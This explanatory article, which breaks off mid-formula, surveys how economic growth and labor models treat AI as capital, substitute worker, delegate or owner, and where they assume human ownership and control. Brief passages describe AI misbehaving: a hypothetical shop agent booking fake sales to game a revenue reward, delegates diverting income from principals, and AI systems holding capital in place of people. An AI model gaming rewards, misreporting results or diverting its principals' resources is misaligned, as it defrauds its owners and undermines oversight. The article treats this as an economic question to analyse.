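# AI as capital, tool or agent in economic models

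## What do economists mean by capital, labor, an agent and an owner?

Economic models of artificial intelligence (AI) are sets of equations that economists use to work out how AI might change output, wages and the distribution of wealth. Most of them follow the capital convention, which treats AI as a machine or technology that people own and direct, like a tractor or a spreadsheet. The convention fits the history of machines well, and it assumes from the start that people receive the income from AI and decide what to use it for and how much of it to build. A model could in principle give AI a different role, including that of an owner, and those assumptions would then change. Explaining how requires a few concepts, most of them from introductory economics.

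### Capital, labor and the flow of income

A factor of production is an input to output that earns a payment for its contribution. Labor, the work people do, is one. Capital is another: a produced, durable input that someone can own, accumulate and sell, and whose income goes to its owner. A lathe is capital, and so is a warehouse or a software package. (Land earns income for an owner too, but nobody produced it, and many growth models leave it out.)

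A production function relates these inputs to output. The usual shorthand is

Y = F(K, L)

where Y is output over a year, K is the stock of capital, L is hours of labor, and F stands for the available technology. More of either input raises output, but by less and less if the other stays fixed.

Now take a firm that hires workers at wage w and rents machines at rate r, and sells its output at a price of 1. It picks K and L to make F(K, L) − wL − rK as large as possible. That means hiring until the last hour of work adds exactly w to output, so the wage equals the marginal product of labor, ∂F/∂L. By the same reasoning r equals ∂F/∂K. If doubling both inputs also doubles output, the two payments exhaust everything the firm makes:

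Y = wL + rK

The fraction wL/Y is the labor share. In the popular Cobb-Douglas form, Y = A·Kᵅ·L¹⁻ᵅ, where A measures productivity, the labor share is always 1 − α, however much capital accumulates. If α is 0.4, workers get 60 cents of every dollar of output.

The firm in this model pays everything it earns to households, as wages for their labor and rent for their capital. Households, which consist of people, spend part of that income on what firms make and save the rest, and the savings become new capital.

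The production function F takes capital K and labor L as two numbers, and other equations in the model distinguish them. K grows with investment and shrinks with wear, while L depends on the size of the population and the hours people are willing to work. The payment for K goes to an owner and the payment for L goes to the worker. So an economist can enter AI into F as either input without yet specifying who gets paid.

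Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, models artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in both mental and physical work, as capital and as labor. One version adds AGI to the capital stock, so that output is A·(K + K_AGI)ᵅ·Lᵝ. Another treats AGI as a second kind of labor, with its own term and its own "wage". In both, the money goes to the people who own the AGI, so the machine's wage is effectively a rental payment. Stiefenhofer also concludes that human wages fall to zero either way, but this doesn't follow from the equations. In a Cobb-Douglas function, more of one input raises the marginal product of the others, and the human wage rises without limit as human hours shrink toward zero. To represent machines that can replace workers, a model has to add machine labor to human labor, as in F(K, L + M), where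 M is hours of machine labor. Then nobody will pay a person more for an hour of work than an equally productive machine-hour costs.

National statisticians already classify AI as an asset. The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for measuring an economy. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the SNA's 2025 revision, classifies AI as "a special type of software" and encourages countries to report it separately. Coyle and Poquiz, in *Making AI Count*, say this introduces AI as a distinct asset, and warn that valuing it remains difficult. The draft chapter also notes that most fixed assets get worse with age, but an AI program that learns may get better as people use it. Workers can also improve as they work, but the accounts still record the program as an asset on somebody's balance sheet.

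### Two meanings of "agent"

To an economist, an agent is a decision maker in a model, such as a household deciding how much to save. It must have choices and an objective of its own, and the economist takes that objective as given and derives the agent's behavior from it. The agent need not be clever or even real (a single "representative" household often stands in for an entire country).

To an engineer, an AI agent is software that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such products. To be included, a product had to do most of a task independently, though it could still rely on a person for critical decisions. It had to pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant making at least three calls to outside tools by itself. It needed write access to a computer, so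 that it could make changes as well as produce text. It also had to cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

None of those requirements concerns income, property or whose goals the software serves. Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop "rather than independent volition". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, likewise treats autonomy as the degree to which software acts without its user's involvement, and adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous even in that sense.

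The two meanings overlap. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines a rational agent as one that selects whatever action it expects to maximize its performance measure, which closely resembles how microeconomics describes rational choice. But Desai and Riedl (2025) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the programmer sets the objective in that framework. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note a similar resemblance in *An Economy of AI Agents*, since developers build AI systems to achieve objectives given the available actions and information, and economists assume that people behave this way. They do not conclude that economists can simply relabel their existing models, because training leaves a system's goals opaque. Even if AI agents are optimizers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They also cite conflicting experiments on large language models,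 the text-trained systems on which current AI agents run. Some find choices consistent with textbook preferences, while others cast doubt on whether those preferences are stable.

Whether to model an AI system as an economic agent therefore depends partly on the system and partly on the model's purpose. An economist can write down an objective even for a thermostat, but this is worth doing only when the objective differs from the owner's, because otherwise the model's predictions don't change. If software perfectly maximizes its owner's profit, the solution is the same as if the owner had made every choice, and the economist can treat the software as part of the production function.

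This is why a system can be highly autonomous and still be only a substitute worker in the model. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, and Hadfield and Koh both borrow an example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The software would choose the products, suppliers and prices, and might run unsupervised for weeks. It would do the work of a very good shop manager without a salary, but a person would set the goal, put up the $100,000 and keep the $1 million.

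### Principals, delegates and owners

Economists also use "agent" in a narrower sense in the theory of principal-agent problems, which Kolt describes as the study of the opportunities, costs and tradeoffs of delegating economic activity to others. The principal has someone else do a task and sets its terms. The other party is the agent, or "delegate", a term with fewer competing meanings. The delegate acts for the principal but may pursue different goals. For example, a sales manager might sell at too low a profit margin to hit a bonus target. The principal would like to prevent this but sees only part of what the manager sees.

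Hadfield and Koh apply the idea to AI, with the designer as the principal and the AI system as the agent. The reward that the designer specifies in training then resembles an employment contract, and both are incomplete because nobody can write down in advance what to do in every situation. This incompleteness is one source of misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its owner or designer intended.

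A delegate in this economic sense needs no legal standing. In law, agency is a relationship between persons that extends the principal's legal personality. Desai and Riedl contrast this with computer science, where an agent is a tool that augments its user's capacity, and they argue that AI agents are fundamentally software. A Canadian tribunal considered the point after an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this defense and held the airline responsible, even though the chatbot had not done what the airline wanted.

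An owner is the party that decides how to use an asset and keeps the income left after other claims, such as wages, interest and taxes. National accountants distinguish the legal owner, whom the law entitles to the benefits of an asset, from the economic owner, who claims the benefits by accepting the risks, as in the draft chapters in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025). Under the draft chapter on digitalization, a customer with a long-term contract for a dedicated server in someone else's data center is the server's economic owner if the customer bears the operating risk. The economic owner is usually the relevant one for a model of income and control, because legal title alone does not show who makes the decisions or keeps the proceeds.

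### The four roles AI can occupy

With these terms in hand, it is possible to say where AI might stand in a model.

| Role | Who chooses? | Whose goals count? | Who receives the income? | Who decides how many copies exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The person using it, step by step | The user's or owner's | The human owner | The human owner, by investing |
| Substitute worker | A person sets the task; the system chooses the steps | The human owner's | The human owner, including what would have been a wage | The human owner, by comparing a copy's cost with its earnings |
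| Delegate | The system, within the authority a principal grants | The principal's, but the system's own goals also affect what happens | The principal by right, less whatever the system diverts | The principal by right, though the system may influence the decision |
| Owner | The system | The system's | The system | The system, out of its own funds |

Software in the online shop could fill any of the four roles. A spreadsheet that tracks stock is a tool, and software that runs the whole shop as instructed is a substitute worker. If that same software starts booking fake sales because its training rewarded reported revenue, it is a delegate, and making it more skilled won't solve the problem for the person who put up the money. The software would be an owner only if the million dollars were its own to spend.

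Much technical progress can therefore happen while AI remains a substitute worker. Staufer and colleagues cite a scale of autonomy that describes the human user, from most to least involved, as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Even a user who only observes can still collect all the profits. An AI system becomes a delegate only if its goals diverge from the user's, and an owner only if it controls property. Capability tests don't measure either of these conditions.

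The ability to be copied separates machines from people more sharply than skill does. The owner of a capable program can run another copy whenever it will earn more than the computing costs, but no employer can add a thousand experienced accountants within days.

### Three cases on the line between things and people

The economist Anton Korinek has described the usual view as treating humans as agents and machines as objects. Some historical cases fit this view badly.

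Enslaved people did labor, but the law treated them as capital. In the American South before the Civil War, slaveholders bought and sold them, borrowed against them and left them to heirs, and the law also gave slaveholders ownership of enslaved women's children. A production function for a plantation would give the same output whether it counted the people in the fields as labor (L) or capital (K), but counting them as capital would hide that they had aims of their own. Slaveholders knew this and paid for overseers and patrols to suppress those aims. Enslaved people were classed as capital because of law and force, not because of their abilities. (The comparison with AI concerns only bookkeeping and implies nothing about the moral status of software.) Milder exclusions also show how far ownership depends on legal recognition. Hadfield and Koh recount that in ancient Athens, only registered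 citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract, and citizens had to be male and have two Athenian parents.

Economists count horses as capital because a horse owns nothing, though one could make a case for counting them as labor, since they hauled and plowed alongside paid workers. A horse is also a delegate of sorts, because its wants often differ from its rider's, but it has no money with which to act on them. Its owner pays for its hay and decides whether it breeds. When tractors and trucks could do the same work for less, horses had no savings to live on and no vote, and owners bred fewer of them. A human worker whose wage collapses is also in a bad position, but is better protected than the horses were as long as the worker still has property or political rights.

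Corporations are the reverse case, since they own a great deal and are not people. The United Nations' *Institutional units and sectors, economic territory and residence*, another draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, defines the units that can own assets, take on debts and be held legally responsible for their decisions. These include households and legal or social entities such as corporations, governments and non-profit institutions. But corporations don't prove that an artificial entity can be an owner in the full sense, because shareholders ultimately control them and the accounts record no final consumption by them, meaning the use of goods and services to satisfy human wants. A corporation produces and accumulates, but the claims on its wealth can generally be traced to people, sometimes through holding companies and pension funds. Non-profits fit this pattern less neatly, because their rules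 bar anyone who controls them from taking the surplus, though people still run them for purposes that people chose.

An AI system that owned assets in its own name would probably need some form of legal personhood, and it could resemble a corporation with no shareholders. If it spent money on its own goals, the national accounts would have no obvious place to record the spending, because the United Nations draft defines a household as one or more natural persons and a corporation does not consume.

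## How do growth and labor models represent AI?

In the best-known growth and labor models, people own the AI and firms decide where to use it, but the models otherwise have little in common. Their forecasts range from a productivity gain that would be hard to spot in the statistics to an economy that doubles about every four years. The forecasts differ mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about how much human work AI can replace and what stays scarce afterward.

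### Task models

Labor economists usually break production into tasks. In the 1998 model by Joseph Zeira that started this line of work, a worker can do any task, but a machine can do a task only after someone has invented the right machine, and a firm buys the machine only if it costs less than the worker. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, write the idea compactly. If a firm assigns capital k(i) and labor l(i) to task i, the amount of the task that gets done is

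y(i) = k(i) + l(i) if machines can do the task

y(i) = l(i) if they can't

AI has no equation of its own here. Progress in AI just moves tasks from the lower line to the upper one.

In this setup, if tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, the function's α is the share of tasks that machines do. Automating another tenth of all tasks then lowers the labor share by ten percentage points.

Automation need not lower wages. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed the modern task model, separate two of its effects. Automation displaces workers from the tasks that machines take over, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the work that people still do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), in a review of their work, notes that the net effect on labor demand depends on which effect is larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that new tasks at which people are better than machines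 can counter the displacement, and that inventors have more reason to create such tasks when automation holds wages down.

Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks will protect workers from automation for long. The seemingly new job of prompt engineering, for example, consists of planning, writing, reading and evaluating, all of which people did before. If all jobs are combinations of a fixed set of small mental operations, a machine that can perform those operations can also do jobs that nobody has thought of yet.

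Throughout this literature, firms decide whether to automate. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), for example, firms take wages and the cost of AI as given and choose workers or AI for each task. They don't automate everything they technically could, because somebody has to check the output, fit the system into the business and accept liability when it fails.

### Acemoglu's productivity estimate

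In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) uses the task model to make a ten-year forecast for the United States. The forecast relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that relates savings in one part of an economy to productivity in the whole. If an activity accounts for 5 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.5 percent. So the forecast needs only the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects and the average saving on each.

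Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could substantially help with 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value. The estimate builds on ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of what language models can do. He assumes that only 23 percent of those tasks will be worth automating within the decade, which leaves 4.6 percent. He puts the labor saving in an affected task at 27 percent, the average from two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support. Labor makes up about 57 percent of the cost of such tasks, so the overall saving per task is about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years (the published ceiling is 0.66 percent), or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Acemoglu then cuts the figure to about 0.53 percent, arguing that the experiments covered tasks that are easy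 for AI to learn and that the remaining ones will be harder.

The 23 percent is the weakest of these numbers. It comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who studied when it would pay to build a computer vision system for a particular job. A general-purpose language model can be adapted to a new job with little extra work, so the figure may well be too low for the AI Acemoglu describes. The 27 percent is also dated, because both experiments used early language models.

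*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) redoes the calculation with new experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in frontier models cut their task completion time by 8 percent. Projecting that rate forward gives a much larger result.

| Input | Acemoglu | *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 19.9% | 19.9% |
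| Share of those worth automating | 23% | Not applied |
| Gain on the labor in each task | 27% | 175.1% |
| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Product: gain over ten years | 0.7% | 20% |

The second forecast is 28 times the first. Leaving out the 23 percent filter multiplies the result by 4.3, and the bigger gain per task multiplies it by 6.5.

The 175.1 percent figure can't be used directly in Hulten's formula, which calls for a cost saving, because nobody can save more than 100 percent of a cost. A worker who gets 175 percent more done in an hour needs 64 percent less time for a given task. Putting 64 percent into the formula yields about 7 percent over the decade, or 1.7 percent if the filter is applied again. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, and a 64 percent saving is large. The later evidence suggests that Acemoglu's estimate is too low, but by how much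 depends largely on how many tasks firms will find worth automating, which the newer experiments didn't measure.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites work by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who used Danish administrative records and found that adopting chatbots had small effects on workers' earnings and hours. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* reports that controlled experiments show larger effects on individual tasks, with speedups of 14 to 56 percent. These findings can both be true, because time saved on one task may go into checking the output, other tasks or breaks.

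### Growth in proportion to capital

Adding up savings task by task leaves out the case where machines can replace workers generally, so that an economy short of labor can build more machines instead. Growth economists study this case, and *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews their models in a common notation.

In an ordinary economy, saving alone can't sustain growth. If the number of workers stays fixed, each new machine adds less output than the one before because there are fewer people to run it. Growth fades unless technology improves.

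Now let machines do anything workers do. With units chosen so that one machine replaces one worker, output is

Y = A·(K + L)

where A is what either produces in a year. The thousandth machine adds A, and so does the billionth, because a machine no longer needs a person beside it. Once K is much larger than L, output is roughly A·K, which is why economists call this an AK model. If households save a fraction s of output, the capital stock grows by s·A·K a year, which is a growth rate of s·A. Suppose a dollar of machinery produces 40 cents of output a year and households save a quarter of it. Then capital and output both grow by 10 percent a year, before wear and tear, with no new inventions and no population growth. The labor share shrinks toward zero, since L stays put while K compounds.

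Machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for this to happen. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and capital alone can sustain growth whenever the elasticity between capital and labor stays above 1. Trammell and Korinek note that most estimates put it well below 1 in the economy so far. When the elasticity is below 1, labor is the bottleneck, and an AI that only made capital more productive would raise the labor share, because workers would become scarcer relative to machinery. Wages therefore depend less on how good AI is than on whether completing the job still requires people.

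Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model an intermediate case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Automation advances steadily but never finishes, and the tasks are complements, so more of one can't make up for a lack of another. Automated tasks become cheap, and a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that only people can do, just as the price of a haircut rises with wages even though barbers cut no faster. This "cost disease" can keep growth and the labor share roughly steady through a great deal of automation, and it is one explanation for why two centuries of machinery have not driven the labor share to zero.

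Trammell and Korinek describe the AK case as AI letting capital "self-replicate". In the equations, however, capital grows because households save and firms invest. Machines may build the machines, but nothing gets built unless a person forgoes some consumption to pay for it. (Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* takes up who would own the result.)

### Automating research

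Growth can accelerate further if machines also do research. In a standard model, the yearly addition to technology A depends on the number of researchers and on what people already know. Korinek and Suh let capital do part of the research:

new technology per year = A^θ · (research capital)^Γ · (researchers)^(1−Γ)

Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do. θ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries, and a negative θ means that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more capital, and some of that capital does more research. Write Φ for the automated share of ordinary production. The loop becomes explosive, with output heading to infinity in finite time, when

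Γ > (1 − Φ)·(1 − θ)

If θ is zero, this happens once the automated shares of production and research add up to more than 100 percent, for example 60 percent of production and 50 percent of research. If θ is −2, so that ideas quickly get harder to find, it happens only if machines do more than two-thirds of production, even when all research is automated.

No economy will produce infinite output, and the formula mainly indicates when growth would start to speed up instead of settling down. It also assumes that tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas way, an assumption Korinek and Suh make here for tractability and drop elsewhere. Under that assumption, a huge amount of automated research can compensate for a shortage of human research. If tasks are complements, it can't, and a single slow step, such as waiting for a clinical trial, can hold up everything else. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites Charles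 Jones for this objection, and also cites a 2026 model in which explosive growth is possible despite such bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore an empirical one about whether the last slow steps will be automated before they stop growth from accelerating.

In all of these models, the AI researcher is capital. Korinek and Suh fix the split between research capital and factory capital by assumption, so neither the AI nor anyone else in the model chooses it.

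### AI that can do all work

Korinek and Suh model what would happen to wages if all tasks were eventually automated. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do the tasks below an automation frontier, which moves up the ranking each year. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, perhaps because brains are finite, the frontier eventually passes it and machines can do every task.

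Wages collapse before that point. As automation spreads, the available capital covers more tasks while workers crowd into the few that remain. At first wages rise, because abundant machinery makes the tasks that only workers can do more valuable. Eventually the crowding outweighs this effect. Once an extra hour of labor is worth no more in the remaining human tasks than in the automated ones, workers compete directly with machines, and their wage equals the return on capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, this happens when the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks, Φ/(1 − Φ), reaches the ratio of capital to labor, K/L. In an example with ten times as much capital as labor and strongly complementary tasks, the wage bill climbs until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. It then falls by around 85 percent, reaching its lowest point when machines can do ten-elevenths of them. Wages in such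 an economy could rise for a century without giving workers any warning of the collapse.

Korinek and Suh simulate several paths for automation. In "business as usual", automation removes 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, so some always remain, and output and wages rise together at about 2 percent a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages grow slightly and then collapse, while output growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year. In the aggressive version, full automation takes 5 years and wages collapse after about 3. In a fourth path, many tasks are automated quickly, but the rest are hard to automate and take much longer. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough new capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again.

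The wage collapse under full automation is a more robust result than the 18 percent growth rate, because Korinek and Suh prove that wages collapse however much people save. The growth rate depends on assuming that a unit of capital produces half its own value each year and loses a tenth to wear, and that households respond to these high returns by saving 56 percent of output. If they saved 25 percent, the same economy would grow at only 2.5 percent in the long run. A fixed supply of something essential, such as minerals, would eventually stop growth altogether and make the outlook for wages worse.

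The model also assumes a single "representative" household that owns all the capital and does all the work. When wages collapse, this household's income shifts from wages to capital, and it ends up far richer. For most actual households, the ability to work is worth much more than the shares they own.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a more precise statement about pay. Here AGI is a recipe for turning compute into any kind of work. Replicating an hour of a given kind of work takes a certain amount of compute, perhaps a very large one, but never an infinite one. Compute grows without limit. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" work if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, with energy production and logistics as possible examples, and "supplementary" if the economy can, as with live performance or hospitality. Compute eventually takes over all bottleneck work, though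 people may still do some of it alongside the machines. Some supplementary work may stay with people forever. If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output converges to

Y = A·(Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, A is the output from one unit of it, and H is all human work measured by the compute needed to replicate it.

The cost of the compute that could replace a worker caps the worker's wage, as the cost of any such machine would. The cap equals A, the output per unit of compute, times the compute that the worker saves. Suppose a unit of compute produces $2 of output an hour and replicating a welder takes 15 units. The welder then earns $30 an hour. If the economy's compute grows a thousandfold, the welder's wage stays at $30 because neither of those numbers changes. People who do supplementary work earn less than this cap; if they earned more than the cap, automating their work would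 be cheaper.

In the very long run, labor's share of income therefore goes to zero and nearly everything goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains. Restrepo's upper estimate for the distant future is 10⁵⁴, which would make the capacity of human brains negligible by comparison.

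Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. Some workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the market can't be paying them less than that. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh, because the two results have different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages with full automation are also the same as wages with none. Their collapse is a fall from the peak in between, where workers benefit from machines that can do a lot but not everything, and that is where rich countries are now. Restrepo adds that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, since the people in the AGI-free zone would have to bid against the AGI economy for land and energy.

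The two models also differ on explosive growth. When compute performs scientific work in Restrepo's model, growth is faster but steady, because the model takes the growth of compute as given. If compute grows at 20 percent a year, for example, output might grow at 30 percent. If a fixed share of output bought new compute at a constant price, the same equations would produce explosive growth like that in Korinek and Suh's model. The disagreement over a singularity here therefore depends on whether the economy can reinvest its gains in compute fast enough.

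In Restrepo's model, AI systems work without human "input, guidance, or effort", but the owners of compute receive the income rather than the systems themselves. Restrepo suggests taxing these owners to fund a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land.

### Models that call AI autonomous

Some economists call the AI itself "autonomous" in their models. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes Gillian Hadfield's remark that economists should think of AI as "a novel economic agent" instead of a tool. Its model is one of the most careful treatments of AI agents as coworkers.

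People in the model differ in knowledge, which runs from 0 to 1. Each production opportunity comes with a problem of random difficulty, and a person with knowledge 0.6 can solve 60 percent of these problems. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", but every question takes up some of the solver's time. So firms form hierarchies in which the less knowledgeable do routine work and the experts handle the exceptions. AI turns compute into any number of identical agents with one fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can both pursue production opportunities by itself and give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only give advice.

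This matters for pay, as an example with Ide and Talamàs's numbers shows. Suppose the AI has knowledge 0.85 and takes half a unit of time to answer a question. A person who knows nothing asks about every problem, so they use half an AI agent and produce 0.85 with its help.

- If the AI is autonomous, a whole agent could have produced 0.85 by itself, so half of one costs 0.425. The person keeps the other 0.425.
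- If the AI can only advise, surplus compute sits idle and its price falls to zero. The person keeps the full 0.85.

The most knowledgeable person does better with autonomous AI. She can supervise 13 AI agents, stepping in only when they get stuck, and earn twice what she would make alone. If AI can only advise, she has nobody to supervise. Total output is also higher with autonomous AI, because no compute is idle. Without autonomy, the least knowledgeable people do better, but the owners of compute do much worse. The result depends on there being enough production opportunities. In an extension where compute exceeds those opportunities, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI is out of work.

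The AI in the model has no preferences of its own. The humans maximize their income, so owners of compute rent it to the highest bidder, and firms decide whether to use an AI agent as a worker, as an adviser or not at all. The AI is a substitute for a human in the first role and an advanced tool in the second. "Autonomous" describes the range of jobs the AI can do.

RAND, an American research organization, has published a comparison of the same two possibilities for economic growth. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, contrasts a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace them. Output in Agent World is

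Y = Kᵅ·[A·(L + ωM)]¹⁻ᵅ

where M is the number of AI agents and ω is how many human workers each is worth. In Tool World, M is zero and AI helps only by making human researchers more productive. Agents in Agent World also do research on their own, which raises A.

Sytsma acknowledges that many of the parameters are guesswork, so draws them at random from wide ranges and runs 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045. An agent is worth 1 to 10 workers in production and 1 to 20 in research. The number of agents that a unit of computing hardware can support varies by a factor of a thousand. On average, Tool World grows at 2.0 percent a year and Agent World at 5.8 percent, and by 2045 Agent World's GDP is about 3.6 times Tool World's.

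Agent World ends up 3.6 times as large as Tool World on average, but a few simulations in which it becomes several orders of magnitude larger raise that average. Growth rates of 5.8 and 2.0 percent, compounded over 20 years, would make it only about 2.1 times as large. The median difference in growth is 2.6 percentage points, and Tool World comes out ahead in 2 percent of the runs.

Some of the gap is also built into the assumptions. Sytsma acknowledges this, noting that human population growth limits Tool World but not Agent World. An AI tool can raise a researcher's output by at most 90 percent, while an AI agent is always worth at least one whole researcher. The report is best read as working out the consequences of unlimited extra workers. It contributes by suggesting which unknowns matter most, namely how many agents a given amount of hardware can run and how much of its income society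 spends on hardware.

Agent World also assumes that developers have solved alignment, so that the agents reliably do what people want. Sytsma makes this assumption explicitly, to find an upper bound on the benefits, and notes that it fails if the agents' interests diverge from people's or if the returns to their work go mainly to AI systems. To make up for the output lost through 2045, Tool World would need to bring unmodeled benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, which is a small amount compared with the damage from a catastrophe, if there is one to avoid.

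The agents in Agent World are substitute workers. The report also says that they can "replicate themselves", which sounds like something an owner might do, but in the corresponding equation firms buy more hardware and run more agents on it as computing gets cheaper.

### Hardware and software

All the models so far sort inputs into people and machines, even when the two do identical work. The Polish economist Jakub Growiec sorts them by what they do. Trammell and Korinek mention this approach as a complementary view of growth, one based on humanity's capacity to process energy and information. Growiec's starting point is that producing anything takes a physical action and a set of instructions for it. The production function is

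Y = F(X, S)

where X is "hardware", everything that performs physical action, and S is "software", everything that processes information. In the simplest version,

X = human physical labor + physical capital

S = human cognitive work + digital software

People and machines can replace each other within each sum, but hardware and software can't, because production requires both physical action and instructions to guide it. When a horse pulls a plow, the horse is hardware and the farmer steering it supplies the software. Replacing the horse with a tractor changes only the hardware, X.

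This division fits economic history neatly. The Industrial Revolution multiplied X by replacing muscle with engines, but nearly all of S still came from human brains, so cognitive work became the bottleneck and pay for it rose. Computers then began to add to S. In the usual two-input model, a steam engine and a language model both count as K, and a theorist has to change the elasticity of substitution by hand to explain why one raised wages and the other might not. In Growiec's framework, the difference arises because the steam engine adds to X and the language model adds to S.

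Growth depends on whether machines can supply all of S or only most of it. In *Automation, Partial and Full* (2022), Growiec shows that if some essential cognitive steps still need a person, people and machines remain complements in the economy as a whole, even though they compete for individual tasks, and human thinking continues to limit growth. If no such steps remain, both sums can expand with the stock of machines and the AK result holds again. Aghion, Jones and Jones found the same two cases, and no framework can determine which one applies to the real world.

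Growiec treats ownership in the usual way, with machines accumulated out of savings. But cognitive work in his model includes making decisions as well as carrying them out. An instruction adds to S in the same way whether it comes from a manager or a program, so a firm run by people and one run by software can have identical production functions.

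## Where does human control enter these models?

The assumption that people are in charge enters through equations other than the production function, which doesn't show who runs the firm. These other equations determine who receives the income, who decides what to build and whose welfare counts. The assumption also enters partly through what economists leave out.

### The household's budget

The single household in Korinek and Suh's model rents its labor and capital to firms and divides the proceeds between consumption and new capital. In a general form, its budget constraint is

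C + I = wL + rK + Π

where C is consumption, I is investment and Π is whatever profit firms have left after paying for labor and capital. The left side lists what the household does with its money, and the right side lists where the money comes from. Other models put more items on each side. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which is about developing economies, the household also buys bonds and collects profits from both formal and informal firms, but it is still the only recipient.

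Profit is what remains of output once firms have paid wages and rent, so Π = Y − wL − rK. Put this into the budget constraint and the wage and rental terms cancel:

C + I = Y

The household receives all output under any technology, however much of the work machines do, because there is nobody else in the model to receive it. A monopoly wouldn't change this, because its extra profit would go to the same household.

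The podcast host Robert Wiblin used the same reasoning in an interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud. If people own all the AI, Wiblin asked, won't they receive everything it earns? Duvenaud replied that such protections are worth setting up, which makes human ownership something to secure rather than assume.

An example with an output of 100 shows how much depends on it. At a labor share of 60 percent, people receive 60 in wages and 40 from their capital. If automation cuts the labor share to 5 percent, they receive 5 in wages and 95 from capital, which is still 100. Now suppose people own only a fraction h of the capital and AI systems own the rest. With λ as the labor share, people's income is

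Y·[λ + h·(1 − λ)]

| Labor share | Capital that people own | Wages | People's capital income | People's total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 5% | All | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 60% | Half | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% | Half | 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 5% | None | 5 | 0 | 5 |

People lose 0.4 units of income for each percentage point of capital that passes to AI when the labor share is 60 percent, and 0.95 units when it is 5 percent. So the assumption that people own all the capital matters more in the automated economies that the AGI models describe than in an economy like today's.

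People could receive a smaller share of output without becoming poor, as long as the things they need didn't become much more expensive. If full automation also raised output to 1,000, people who owned half the capital would receive 525, more than five times what they started with. The example leaves out how AI would come to own half the capital and whether its share would keep growing.

### The other assumptions

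Ownership is one of six places where a standard model puts people in control.

| Assumption | Where it appears | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| People own all the capital | Rent and profit go into the household's budget | An owner that isn't a household |
| Firms use capital as they choose | The firm picks the amount of capital for each task | A machine with some say over its own use |
| Capital multiplies only when people invest | New capital is what the household doesn't consume | Machines that pay for their own copies |
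| Only human consumption counts as welfare | The objective is the household's utility, u(C) | A value for what AI systems use or want |
| Enforcing property costs nothing | No equation; courts, police and theft are absent | Enforcement costs and a risk of seizure |
| Machines don't act strategically | No equation; capital is a quantity with no aims | A player that anticipates what people will do |

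Economists write down their assumptions about ownership, use, investment and welfare, so readers can check them. Their assumptions about enforcement and strategy are easier to miss because they don't write down that the courts work or that the machines aren't planning anything.

The investment assumption is why the 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenario depends so heavily on saving. How much the household saves depends in turn on its patience, and once machines can do all work, long-run growth is

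(A − δ − ρ)/η

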